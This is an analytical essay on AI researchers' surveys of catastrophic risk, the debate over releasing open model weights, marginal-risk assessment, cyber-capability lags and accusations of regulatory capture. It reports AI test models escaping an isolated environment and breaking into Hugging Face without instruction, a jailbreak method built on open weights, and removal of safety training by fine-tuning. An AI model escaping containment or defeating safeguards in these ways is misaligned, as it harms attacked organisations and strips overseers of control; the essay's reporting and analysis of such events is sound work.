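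A critic could reply, just as truthfully, that almost half put the chance below 10 per cent and three quarters put it below 25 per cent. Nine in ten people invited did not answer, the critic could add, and the question covered more than extinction. The critic could also cite the 2023 round, in which 55 per cent of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

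Neither account is false, but each leaves out the other's figures. They mainly disagree about how small a probability deserves action, and no survey can settle that. AI researchers are guessing about something that has never happened, whereas aircraft engineers can draw on records of past crashes. The signatory can answer that a guess of 10 per cent from informed people is still a reason for caution when the loss could be permanent.

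Some common summaries of the surveys are wrong however the results are interpreted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the 2023 survey, recalls headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. These headlines presented a median as the researchers' collective view and omitted that the question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that everyone who completed it was asked two questions about such outcomes, and that three of the four wordings produced a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the figure was not a fluke of one question, but it does not answer the UCL team's objection to asking for a probability, which all four wordings do.

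### Why the experts disagree

To find out what lies behind these differences, Field asked his 111 respondents whether they agreed with nine statements. Certain beliefs tended to go together. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

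Many researchers must have held a mix of the two groups' views, because Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was 0.25 or more, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These two beliefs are compatible, but people who hold both would be unlikely to sign either side's letters.

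Field also tested respondents' knowledge. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. The least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts, and Field concluded that better explanations would help. But worry may equally lead to knowledge, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, several from Field's own fellowship, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

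### The missing question about model weights

No published survey appears to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers whether developers should release the weights of their most capable models. The closest is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which asked machine-learning researchers how openly scientists should share their work. Each respondent rated three of six aspects of research on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". The question measured support for open science as a professional norm, not opinions on publishing a dangerous model, and the answers predate Llama by at least two years.

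*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a YouCongress poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open-source models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The Joint Statement avoids this hard case. The split reveals little about the field unless YouCongress drew its experts from a defined population. The question also leaves out the much larger number of models that pose no such danger.

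Indirect evidence on whether researchers favour open release is mixed. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 73 per cent of respondents saw reason for substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, which is the main argument against open weights. The same share were this concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 per cent about AI worsening inequality. Both concerns could be reasons to prevent a few people from controlling AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to keep more of their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. The interviewees often worried that this would concentrate power, but someone who fears secret development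 might prefer government inspectors to public release.

Neither side can show that AI researchers as a whole support its position on openness. A useful survey would need separate questions about today's open models and about a future model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because many researchers might well answer them differently.

### How far the answers can be trusted

Non-response is the most serious weakness. About 10 per cent of those invited answered AI Impacts' survey in 2024, and 51 per cent of the people who answered the extinction questions gave a figure of 10 per cent or more. The true share among those invited could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, to about 95 per cent, if none would have. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows how much the result depends on assuming that non-respondents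 resemble respondents. Grace and colleagues checked this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to answer. The bias may also run in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

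Publishing in machine learning is also a different skill from judging how a technology will affect society. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They cite a 2022 study that asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' lower figure may not be more accurate, because a good record on elections or wars may not carry over to an event without precedent.

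AI Impacts' surveys probably under-represent the researchers closest to the most advanced models, because AI Impacts finds respondents through conferences and journals, where the leading companies now publish less. Interviews with insiders do not fill this gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes videos in which the non-profit Palisade Research questioned twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of extinction at about a half and another at 10 per cent or more, but Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledged that they were not representative.

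The answers are also old. AI Impacts' latest figures were 21 months old when it published them, and UCL's respondents had answered five months earlier still. Both surveys took place before the break-ins by AI models in 2026 that prompted that October's scientists' letter. The news site Cybernews has since polled 103 researchers online, from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40 per cent wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping.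 Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, and Cybernews worded its question differently from AI Impacts, so the poll cannot show how far opinion has moved since 2024.

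## The argument that openness makes AI safer

No survey shows how many AI researchers believe that openness makes AI safer. The Joint Statement asserts the claim in a single sentence. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a fuller argument for it six weeks earlier, in testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023.

LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the senators that open release lets more people test advanced models and identify vulnerabilities, "which can then be mitigated in a transparent way by an open community". He expected safer products and faster progress to follow, and he preferred open development to work "behind closed doors by a handful of companies". His testimony and the counter-statements together contain five claims:

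1. Outsiders can inspect an open model.
2. The more people inspect it, the more flaws they find.
3. Once people know about a flaw, someone fixes it.
4. Defenders get the same tools as attackers.
5. A few companies have less power over AI.

The first three claims are linked, because inspection improves safety only if it leads to repairs. Open release could also give defenders better tools and spread power more widely, even if nobody found any flaws.

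LeCun conceded that some models should stay closed, and he recommended sharing "current technologies". He also told the senators that language models had limited ability to reason and were far from human intelligence. If a model can do little damage, its flaws do little harm while people look for them. His argument is therefore strongest for the models of 2023, and he offered no test for when a later model would be too capable to publish.

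### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone who has a model's weights can test it however they like, fine-tune it to see how its behaviour changes, and study its internal activity. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that several kinds of research on safety and security need this access. Closed developers regularly retire models, so other researchers cannot repeat earlier experiments, and their safety filters can block the behaviour a researcher wants to study. At least five of the paper's 25 authors had signed the Joint Statement, and another, Dawn Song, had signed the CAIS statement.

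The same authors conceded that weights alone are not enough for some of this work. To trace a bias to its source, a researcher has to compare the model with its training data, which developers of open models seldom publish. A good test score also means little if the training data contained the test questions.

A programmer can read a line of code and see what it does, but a single model weight is one number among billions and means nothing by itself. Researchers therefore learn about a model mostly by watching how it behaves, and they can discover that it gives dangerous answers without finding out what part of the model causes them.

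In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made a detailed early case against publishing the most capable models. They agreed that outsiders should inspect these models but doubted that everyone needed the weights. Testing a model's responses requires only permission to send it questions. Research on its inner workings needs almost complete access, but they thought the methods were still too immature for the largest models. Developers could give selected auditors and researchers deeper access under contract, or pay members of the public to report failures. OpenAI had offered $20,000 in prizes for such reports on ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but these revealed little that its own testers had not already noticed.

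All of these alternatives depend on the developer's consent. Seger and colleagues admitted that a company could pick a friendly auditor, and they wanted governments to consider making audits compulsory. Until a government does so, open weights let a critic examine the model even if the developer objects, which private access does not.

### Why repairs are harder than in software

LeCun reminded the senators that open-source programs run the internet's infrastructure, and two days later LAION cited Linux to support its claim that open models are inherently safer. The analogy holds only if people can repair a model the way they repair a program. When somebody finds a mistake in open software, a programmer changes a few lines and most users get the fix through an automatic update. Seger and colleagues compared this process with repairing advanced AI models, drawing on Shevlane and Dafoe's earlier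 analysis of when publication helps defenders more than attackers.

| Question | Ordinary software | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find the flaw without publication? | Often | Less often, because the weights reveal ways to attack the model |
| How hard is a repair? | Usually easy | Often slow and expensive |
| Does the repair remove the flaw? | Usually | Often only in part |
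| Do users receive it? | Usually, through automatic updates | Nobody can make sure that they do |

The last row makes software look better than it is, since many people never install updates for ordinary programs, as Seger and colleagues acknowledged. But they argued that a software update normally protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability that some users want. Those users, especially malicious ones, have a reason to keep the old version.

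Closed models are just as hard to interpret, so their developers may not be able to truly fix a flaw either. But they can put a filter in front of the model or replace the model for every user at once. Open release therefore helps people find flaws, but leaves them less sure that any given copy is free of them.

Researchers used the weights of open models to develop a method of defeating safeguards that also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seger and colleagues counted this as a danger of openness, because publishing one model had exposed others. A supporter of openness could reply that open weights had helped outsiders find a weakness in products whose developers would never have given them the weights.

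Even in software, public access does not guarantee that anyone finds the flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that a closed model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The model's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that LAION had cited, found 948 potential flaws and cost $1.2 million. The code had been public for years, but finding these flaws also took a great deal of computing power and money. The case still supports open software, because OpenAI could search the code and the projects' owners patched what it reported. The figures are OpenAI's own, and it published them to promote the model.

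### Tools for defenders and the spread of power

LAION had pointed out that users can run an open model without sending private data to another firm. That helps a security team after a break-in, when the evidence may include passwords and customer records. It also helps attackers, because the model's developer can't observe what they do with it. Giving both sides the same tool helps defenders only if they can make better use of it, for instance because they know their own systems and can repair them.

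The claim about power concerns the danger that a few companies or governments might abuse their control of AI. Kapoor and colleagues argued that a closed developer alone decides what its model may do, while other people can adapt an open one to different values. They were less confident that openness would increase competition. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and publishing the models does not make ownership of chips or data centres less concentrated. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, reports Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 per cent of the revenue. Krikorian is Mozilla's chief technology officer and supports open models, but his figures suggest that their wide use has not yet taken much economic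 power from closed developers.

LeCun's picture of an open industry partly conflicts with the aim of spreading power. He wanted an open model to become a standard that everyone built on, instead of "dozens of companies building many different AI models". Kapoor and colleagues warned that when many products depend on the same model they can all fail together, as computers around the world did when researchers found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors. They expected open models to reduce this danger because people customise them, but Seger and colleagues pointed out that customised copies can inherit the original's faults. A single open standard could therefore give many people control over how they use AI but leave them all with the same weaknesses.

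LeCun also told the senators that open release would help the United States improve its models faster than potential adversaries could build on them. By August 2026, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). Openness had spread capability widely, but LeCun had expected American models to set the standard.

### The case for withholding some models

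Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had done more good than harm so far, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they argued that some models developed in the next few years might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that publishing such models would help attackers more than defenders. They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, such as releasing a model in stages and watching how people use it. They concluded that some models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially", and that governments should enforce this if necessary.

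The premise about attackers is the most disputable, and they themselves called it tentative, because the balance varies with the model and the use. People who download an open model do not have to use the developer's filters, and they can reverse its safety training. But society may improve its defences, so a model too dangerous to publish one year may be safe to publish later.

Krikorian answered the objection that nobody can withdraw a released model. A closed developer can cut off access, he wrote, but only for its own customers, and the attackers people worry about were never customers. Developers in China and Europe publish powerful models anyway. His argument is good when equivalent models are already available, because one American company's restraint would not then keep the capability from criminals. It does not justify publishing a model that is ahead of all the others, because attackers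 cannot yet download one with the same capabilities.

### Marginal risk, applied to cyberattacks

The disagreement is about marginal risk, the danger that open release adds to what attackers can already do. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating this risk and apply them to automated vulnerability detection, in which attackers use software to search other software for weaknesses.

1. Name the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
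2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Attackers already had "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual input until it fails, and free testing kits. They also had a natural advantage, since they need only one weakness and defenders have to cover them all.
3. Establish which defences exist. Organisations build security in layers, search their own systems for weaknesses and pay outsiders to report them.
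4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with an open model. They also asked how much protection closed models offered. A closed developer can monitor requests, but a request to find weaknesses may well come from a defender, so the developer has trouble telling misuse from ordinary security work.
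5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain malicious code.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would pay to use them, and that more capable models would not sharply change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk of open models in vulnerability detection was low at the time. The same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and ran on ordinary laptops, and good defences were hard to find. A general statement that openness makes AI safer or more dangerous leaves out this difference between uses.

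Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. An incomplete study's conclusion may still be right, but the study alone cannot show that open release raises the risk.

The framework has limits, most of which its authors listed. It gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also excludes scenarios in which AI itself takes control, so a low marginal risk would not answer a CAIS signatory who fears that outcome.

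*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot be conclusive, because users may later fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its protections.

### The Columbia Convening's research agenda

The Joint Statement's organisers tried to turn its general claim into practical work. On 19 November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 experts to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024), a working group spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. The group included Camille François, Audrey Tang and Deborah Raji, who had all signed the Joint Statement, as well as Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face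 and Sayash Kapoor. The French government co-sponsored the meeting as a step towards its own AI summit in February 2025.

The participants produced an agenda with five subjects:

- harms that existing definitions of safety leave out, such as those from AI in warfare and public benefits systems
- tools that developers of open systems need in order to make them safe
- classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful content going into or coming out of a model
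- the risks of agents, meaning AI systems that act in the world as well as producing text
- ways for the public and neglected communities to influence how developers build AI

The participants reported that open developers lacked safety tools and expertise, that high costs held them back, and that there was no common standard for testing harmful-content classifiers. Many of the available tools and datasets were centred on the West. Public access had evidently not produced all the safety work that defenders of openness predict.

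Most of the agenda would help well-meaning developers build safer products, but it would do less to stop malicious ones, who can leave the classifier out. The five subjects did not include the question that divided the signatories in 2023, which was whether some models are too dangerous to publish and how anyone would know. The participants were far-sighted about agents. Twenty months before agents broke into the company where Jernite worked, they warned that mistakes by systems that act on their own could do direct and irreversible harm, and that a series of harmless-looking actions could add up to a harmful one.

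### Testing a model before publishing it

OpenAI applied a version of the marginal-risk test in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company delayed the release in July for extra safety tests. Its staff fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions, because testing the original version would not show what an attacker could turn it into. Seger and colleagues had asked for assessments of this kind. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than other models, open or closed, and published it.

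People have since released hundreds of versions of the model without safeguards, as the test was meant to anticipate. Özcan and colleagues at a European think tank object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing and let no outsider oversee the decision. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

A general weakness of using marginal risk to decide on releases is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the ten releases together may add a large one. A fixed limit would avoid this, but it would also forbid models that add nothing to what attackers already have.

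Developers could also try to make the weights themselves safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The model would then have no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back. A determined user could still supply the missing documents, so this works best where the information is hard to find. It suits biology better than cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use the same skills to find weaknesses. Özcan and colleagues also discuss making a finished model "unlearn" risky knowledge. Critics say that such methods damage useful abilities or that attackers can get around them, but Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them.

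They also cite the International AI Safety Report, a UK-led review, which warns that future open-weight models will probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. If so, a 2024 or 2025 finding of low marginal risk cannot justify releases indefinitely.

### How long a closed developer's lead lasts

How much an open release adds also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about that far apart. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

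Such figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, the true lag would be closer to eight months.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag in hacking skills directly, using two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, from problems for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts with ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task. The other is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into without help. The main example is a company network of about 20 machines, where a complete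 attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attacked it ten times.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the separate tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the company network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

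The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and may have slightly underestimated them.

With a lag of this size, anyone can estimate when a capability first seen in a closed model will reach open ones. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put open models five to seven months behind, as Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported. Adding each estimate to April gives these dates:

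| Estimate | Lag | Open model expected to match April's closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Strait | 5 to 7 months | September to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, doubled for private tests | 8 months | December 2026 |

The earliest date looks too early. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July, and AISI and its American counterpart tested it together. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a test of how far models could exploit 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome, the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, and Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels. An average lag describes steady progress better than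 sudden leaps, and AISI had cautioned that open models might not repeat April's jumps on the usual schedule.

The forecast's later dates are harder to check. In October 2026 software makers and researchers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The timing fits the forecast, but the disclosures do not show that attackers were using open models. Defenders with closed models also find and disclose vulnerabilities, and Lambert thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working".

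AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. This is an argument for delaying the release of a leading model without banning it permanently. It assumes that closed developers let defenders use those models, but in July 2026 one company under attack found that they did not.

### The Hugging Face breach

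That month, OpenAI was testing models in an isolated environment. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that the models escaped, reached the internet and used a previously unknown method to break into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do so, and nobody there noticed for several days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). He counted tens of thousands of automated actions.

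Hugging Face's security team first tried to investigate with a closed model from a leading American company, but the model's safeguards hindered the work. ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), a report by a Chinese news agency, quotes Hugging Face's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then switched to an Nvidia-optimised version of GLM-5.2. Delangue told Fortune that open models had let his staff do the work "without asking anyone's permission".

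Supporters of openness could point to an attack by a closed developer's system. Keeping the weights secret had not prevented the harm, and an open model helped the victim respond. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Within days of the news, dozens of companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and many of them then joined an alliance to build open security tools.

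People worried about open weights drew a different lesson from the same events. Perrigo reported that open models were widely thought to be three to six months behind the models that carried out the attack. If that is right, anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. OpenAI could at least stop its own models once it knew about the attack, but nobody could stop every downloaded copy of an open model.

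The breach undermines the idea that proprietary control is enough for safety, though few people on the risk side had claimed that. It also supports the claim about defenders' tools, although GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it did not refuse, and it might not have refused an attacker either. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. Two years earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had noted the underlying difficulty, which is that a closed developer cannot easily distinguish legitimate security work from misuse. They had also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but that assumption failed for Hugging Face in this breach.

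Closed developers can try to solve this by checking who their users are. OpenAI gives security professionals special access to its models through its Daybreak programme, which has thousands of members. Some researchers complained in November 2026 that the limits on its tier for defenders still left them worse off than attackers, who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

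## Accusations of commercial interest, and the companies' own letters

A rule that keeps powerful models away from malicious users may also keep competitors out of the market. Critics of the risk letters suspected that some people who warned of catastrophe stood to gain from the rules they wanted. Other companies gain when open models stay unregulated. These suspicions matter more for an open letter than for a research paper, because readers can check an experiment regardless of who paid for it, while an official who relies on a signatory's informed judgement has to trust the signatory.

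### LeCun's charge and the replies

On 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun replied on X to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. In the post, which DailyAI reproduced, he wrote that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He added that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If they succeed, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*.

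LeCun was accusing the executives of seeking an advantage and the scientists of helping them by mistake. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the ban closed their legal competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen had applied the phrase to AI regulation in a June 2023 essay, which cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

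Andrew Ng went further than LeCun. He told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were lying about some risks to shut down competition, and that they hoped to use the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about strict regulation, Business Insider reported. "Lying is a big word that I haven't used," LeCun wrote, according to VentureBeat. He thought some of the executives were genuinely worried but wrong, and that "an unwarranted superiority complex" led them to trust themselves with AI but not the public.

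Ng's accusation is harder to prove than LeCun's, because it requires evidence that executives privately did not believe their own warnings, and not only that the rules they wanted would shut out open developers.

Hassabis replied on 31 October, the day the Joint Statement appeared. He told CNBC that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He described three kinds of risk: present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by malicious people, and loss of control over future systems as capable as humans. He argued that governments should start discussing the last of these early, and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". His argument gives a reason to regulate, but it could not settle whether the company had a commercial motive. Hassabis linked misuse to who has access to AI systems, and a closed developer's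 safety argument and commercial interest both favour restricting that access.

Hinton replied that he had left Google that May so that he could "speak freely about the existential threat", and he called this a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory". Business Insider also quoted LeCun's response, that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies protect their business by banning open research and open models. LeCun thus accepted that Hinton was sincere, so further proof of sincerity could not count against LeCun's accusation, which now depended entirely on what the proposed rules would do.

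The scientists' proposals are mixed evidence for the accusation of commercial interest. The plan that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had just published would have made companies spend money on safety research and held them legally liable for harm. Companies are unlikely to have invented those demands for their own benefit, although a rich company could meet them more easily than a start-up.

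In an opinion piece for Canada's Globe and Mail, published around the same time, Bengio wrote that the risks were keeping him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun was also kept up at night, but by the possibility that a handful of American and Chinese companies would control AI platforms, and with them what people read and believe.

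The executives LeCun named later campaigned for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (16 July 2026) linked to manifestos by all three and observed that the people with the most money and computing power were "lobbying hardest for regulation". A complex certification process could entrench the largest companies whether or not their leaders wanted it to. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employed the lawyers and security teams it would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle to comply.

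### What companies gain from open models

LeCun worked for Meta, which had its own reasons to favour light rules. The Decoder suggested in 2023 that Meta might want its models to become a standard that other companies built on, as phone makers build on Google's Android. Meta could then sell additional services and benefit from outside developers' work. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not reduce its revenue as it would for a closed developer.

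Other supporters of openness profit in different ways. Hugging Face hosts open models. Mistral built its reputation by publishing them, although in February 2024 it withheld the weights of its most capable model, Mistral Large, and began selling access to it through Microsoft. Investors benefit because start-ups need less money to begin when they can adapt a free model. One such investor, Andreessen Horowitz, led a large investment in Mistral in December 2023.

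Nvidia sells processors to developers of both open and closed models. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* (2026) argued that Nvidia would lose the most if the market narrowed to a few closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to develop their own chips. A wide market for open models gives Nvidia many more buyers.

People who allege regulatory capture usually mean heavy regulation that keeps newcomers out. But companies can also capture a rule-maker by persuading it to exempt them or to do nothing, and accusing others of capture can help them do so. In August 2025, after Amodei had called for more regulation, Nvidia accused his company of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" (Fortune, 2025). Amodei had called open source a "red herring" in this debate because outsiders cannot read a language model as they would a program. Nvidia's accusation may have been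 correct, but it was also defending its sales.

### Openness as a business strategy

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker criticised both groups of companies in *Open (For Business)*, an August 2023 paper that *Nature* published in revised form the following year. Widder was a researcher at Cornell Tech, West helped run the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, and Whittaker was president of the messaging service Signal. They agreed with LeCun that concentrated power was a central danger of AI, but they did not think open models would do much to reduce it.

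They argue that a developer needs more than a model. Training a large model, or serving one to millions of people, takes processors, data and a great deal of human labour, including the poorly paid work of labelling examples and rating answers, none of which comes with a downloaded model. A start-up that builds on a free model will probably still rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so openness may change which companies make money without spreading it much more widely.

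They also argued that a company can gain from giving software away. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the free toolkits that most researchers use to build neural networks. Outsiders improve the toolkits without pay, and their work fits easily into the companies' products. New hires also arrive already knowing how to use the toolkits. The same reasoning applies to a widely used open model.

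Widder, West and Whittaker accepted that the most open projects let people examine, reuse and extend AI systems, but they thought spreading power would also require other measures, such as competition law. The Joint Statement's organisers conceded part of this argument when they wrote that powerful firms can twist open source to consolidate their position.

The accusation of commercial interest weakens the claim that openness spreads power more than it weakens the claim that openness improves safety. An open model can entrench Meta and still let a university researcher discover a dangerous fault. The accusation also doesn't support licensing, which might entrench other companies.

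### Did views change when interests did?

A speaker's financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not make the speaker's claim false. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers, for example, does not depend on Nvidia's chip sales. Financial interest should count most where there is little independent evidence, as with forecasts about future systems.

Many signatories had no obvious commercial interest, so money explains little about why they disagree. Hinton had given up his job at Google, and Andrew Barto was a retired professor. On the other side, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane had built their reputations by exposing faults in AI systems, including open ones.

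For people and companies with a commercial interest, a useful test is whether their views changed when that interest changed. LeCun is the clearest case, because he left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, AMI Labs, and no longer had a reason to defend Meta's strategy.

Some evidence suggests that Meta's strategy followed LeCun's opinions more than the reverse. In 2023, The Decoder defended him by arguing that such an eminent scientist could choose his employer and might have originated the policy himself. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun said at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026 that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to open Llama 2. He said that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had argued vehemently for release, and that Zuckerberg eventually agreed. He also said that talk of restricting publications was among his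 reasons for leaving. Both statements make him look good, but they are consistent with what he said publicly at the time.

He kept his view after he left. In a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he argued that people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants. He warned that culture and democracy would suffer if a few American and Chinese companies owned all the assistants. He called claims about cyberattacks and biological weapons "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. In the speech, he did not accuse his opponents of having a commercial motive, and he said some of them were his friends.

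LeCun also promoted Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train a shared open model. Each would train on its own data and send only the resulting parameters to the others. He said he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in the idea, but "that didn't quite fly".

At VivaTech in June 2026, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported that at the same event he condemned a US government order that kept foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He called that order medieval too. His objection to the order suggests that he was not motivated only by a wish to hurt Anthropic.

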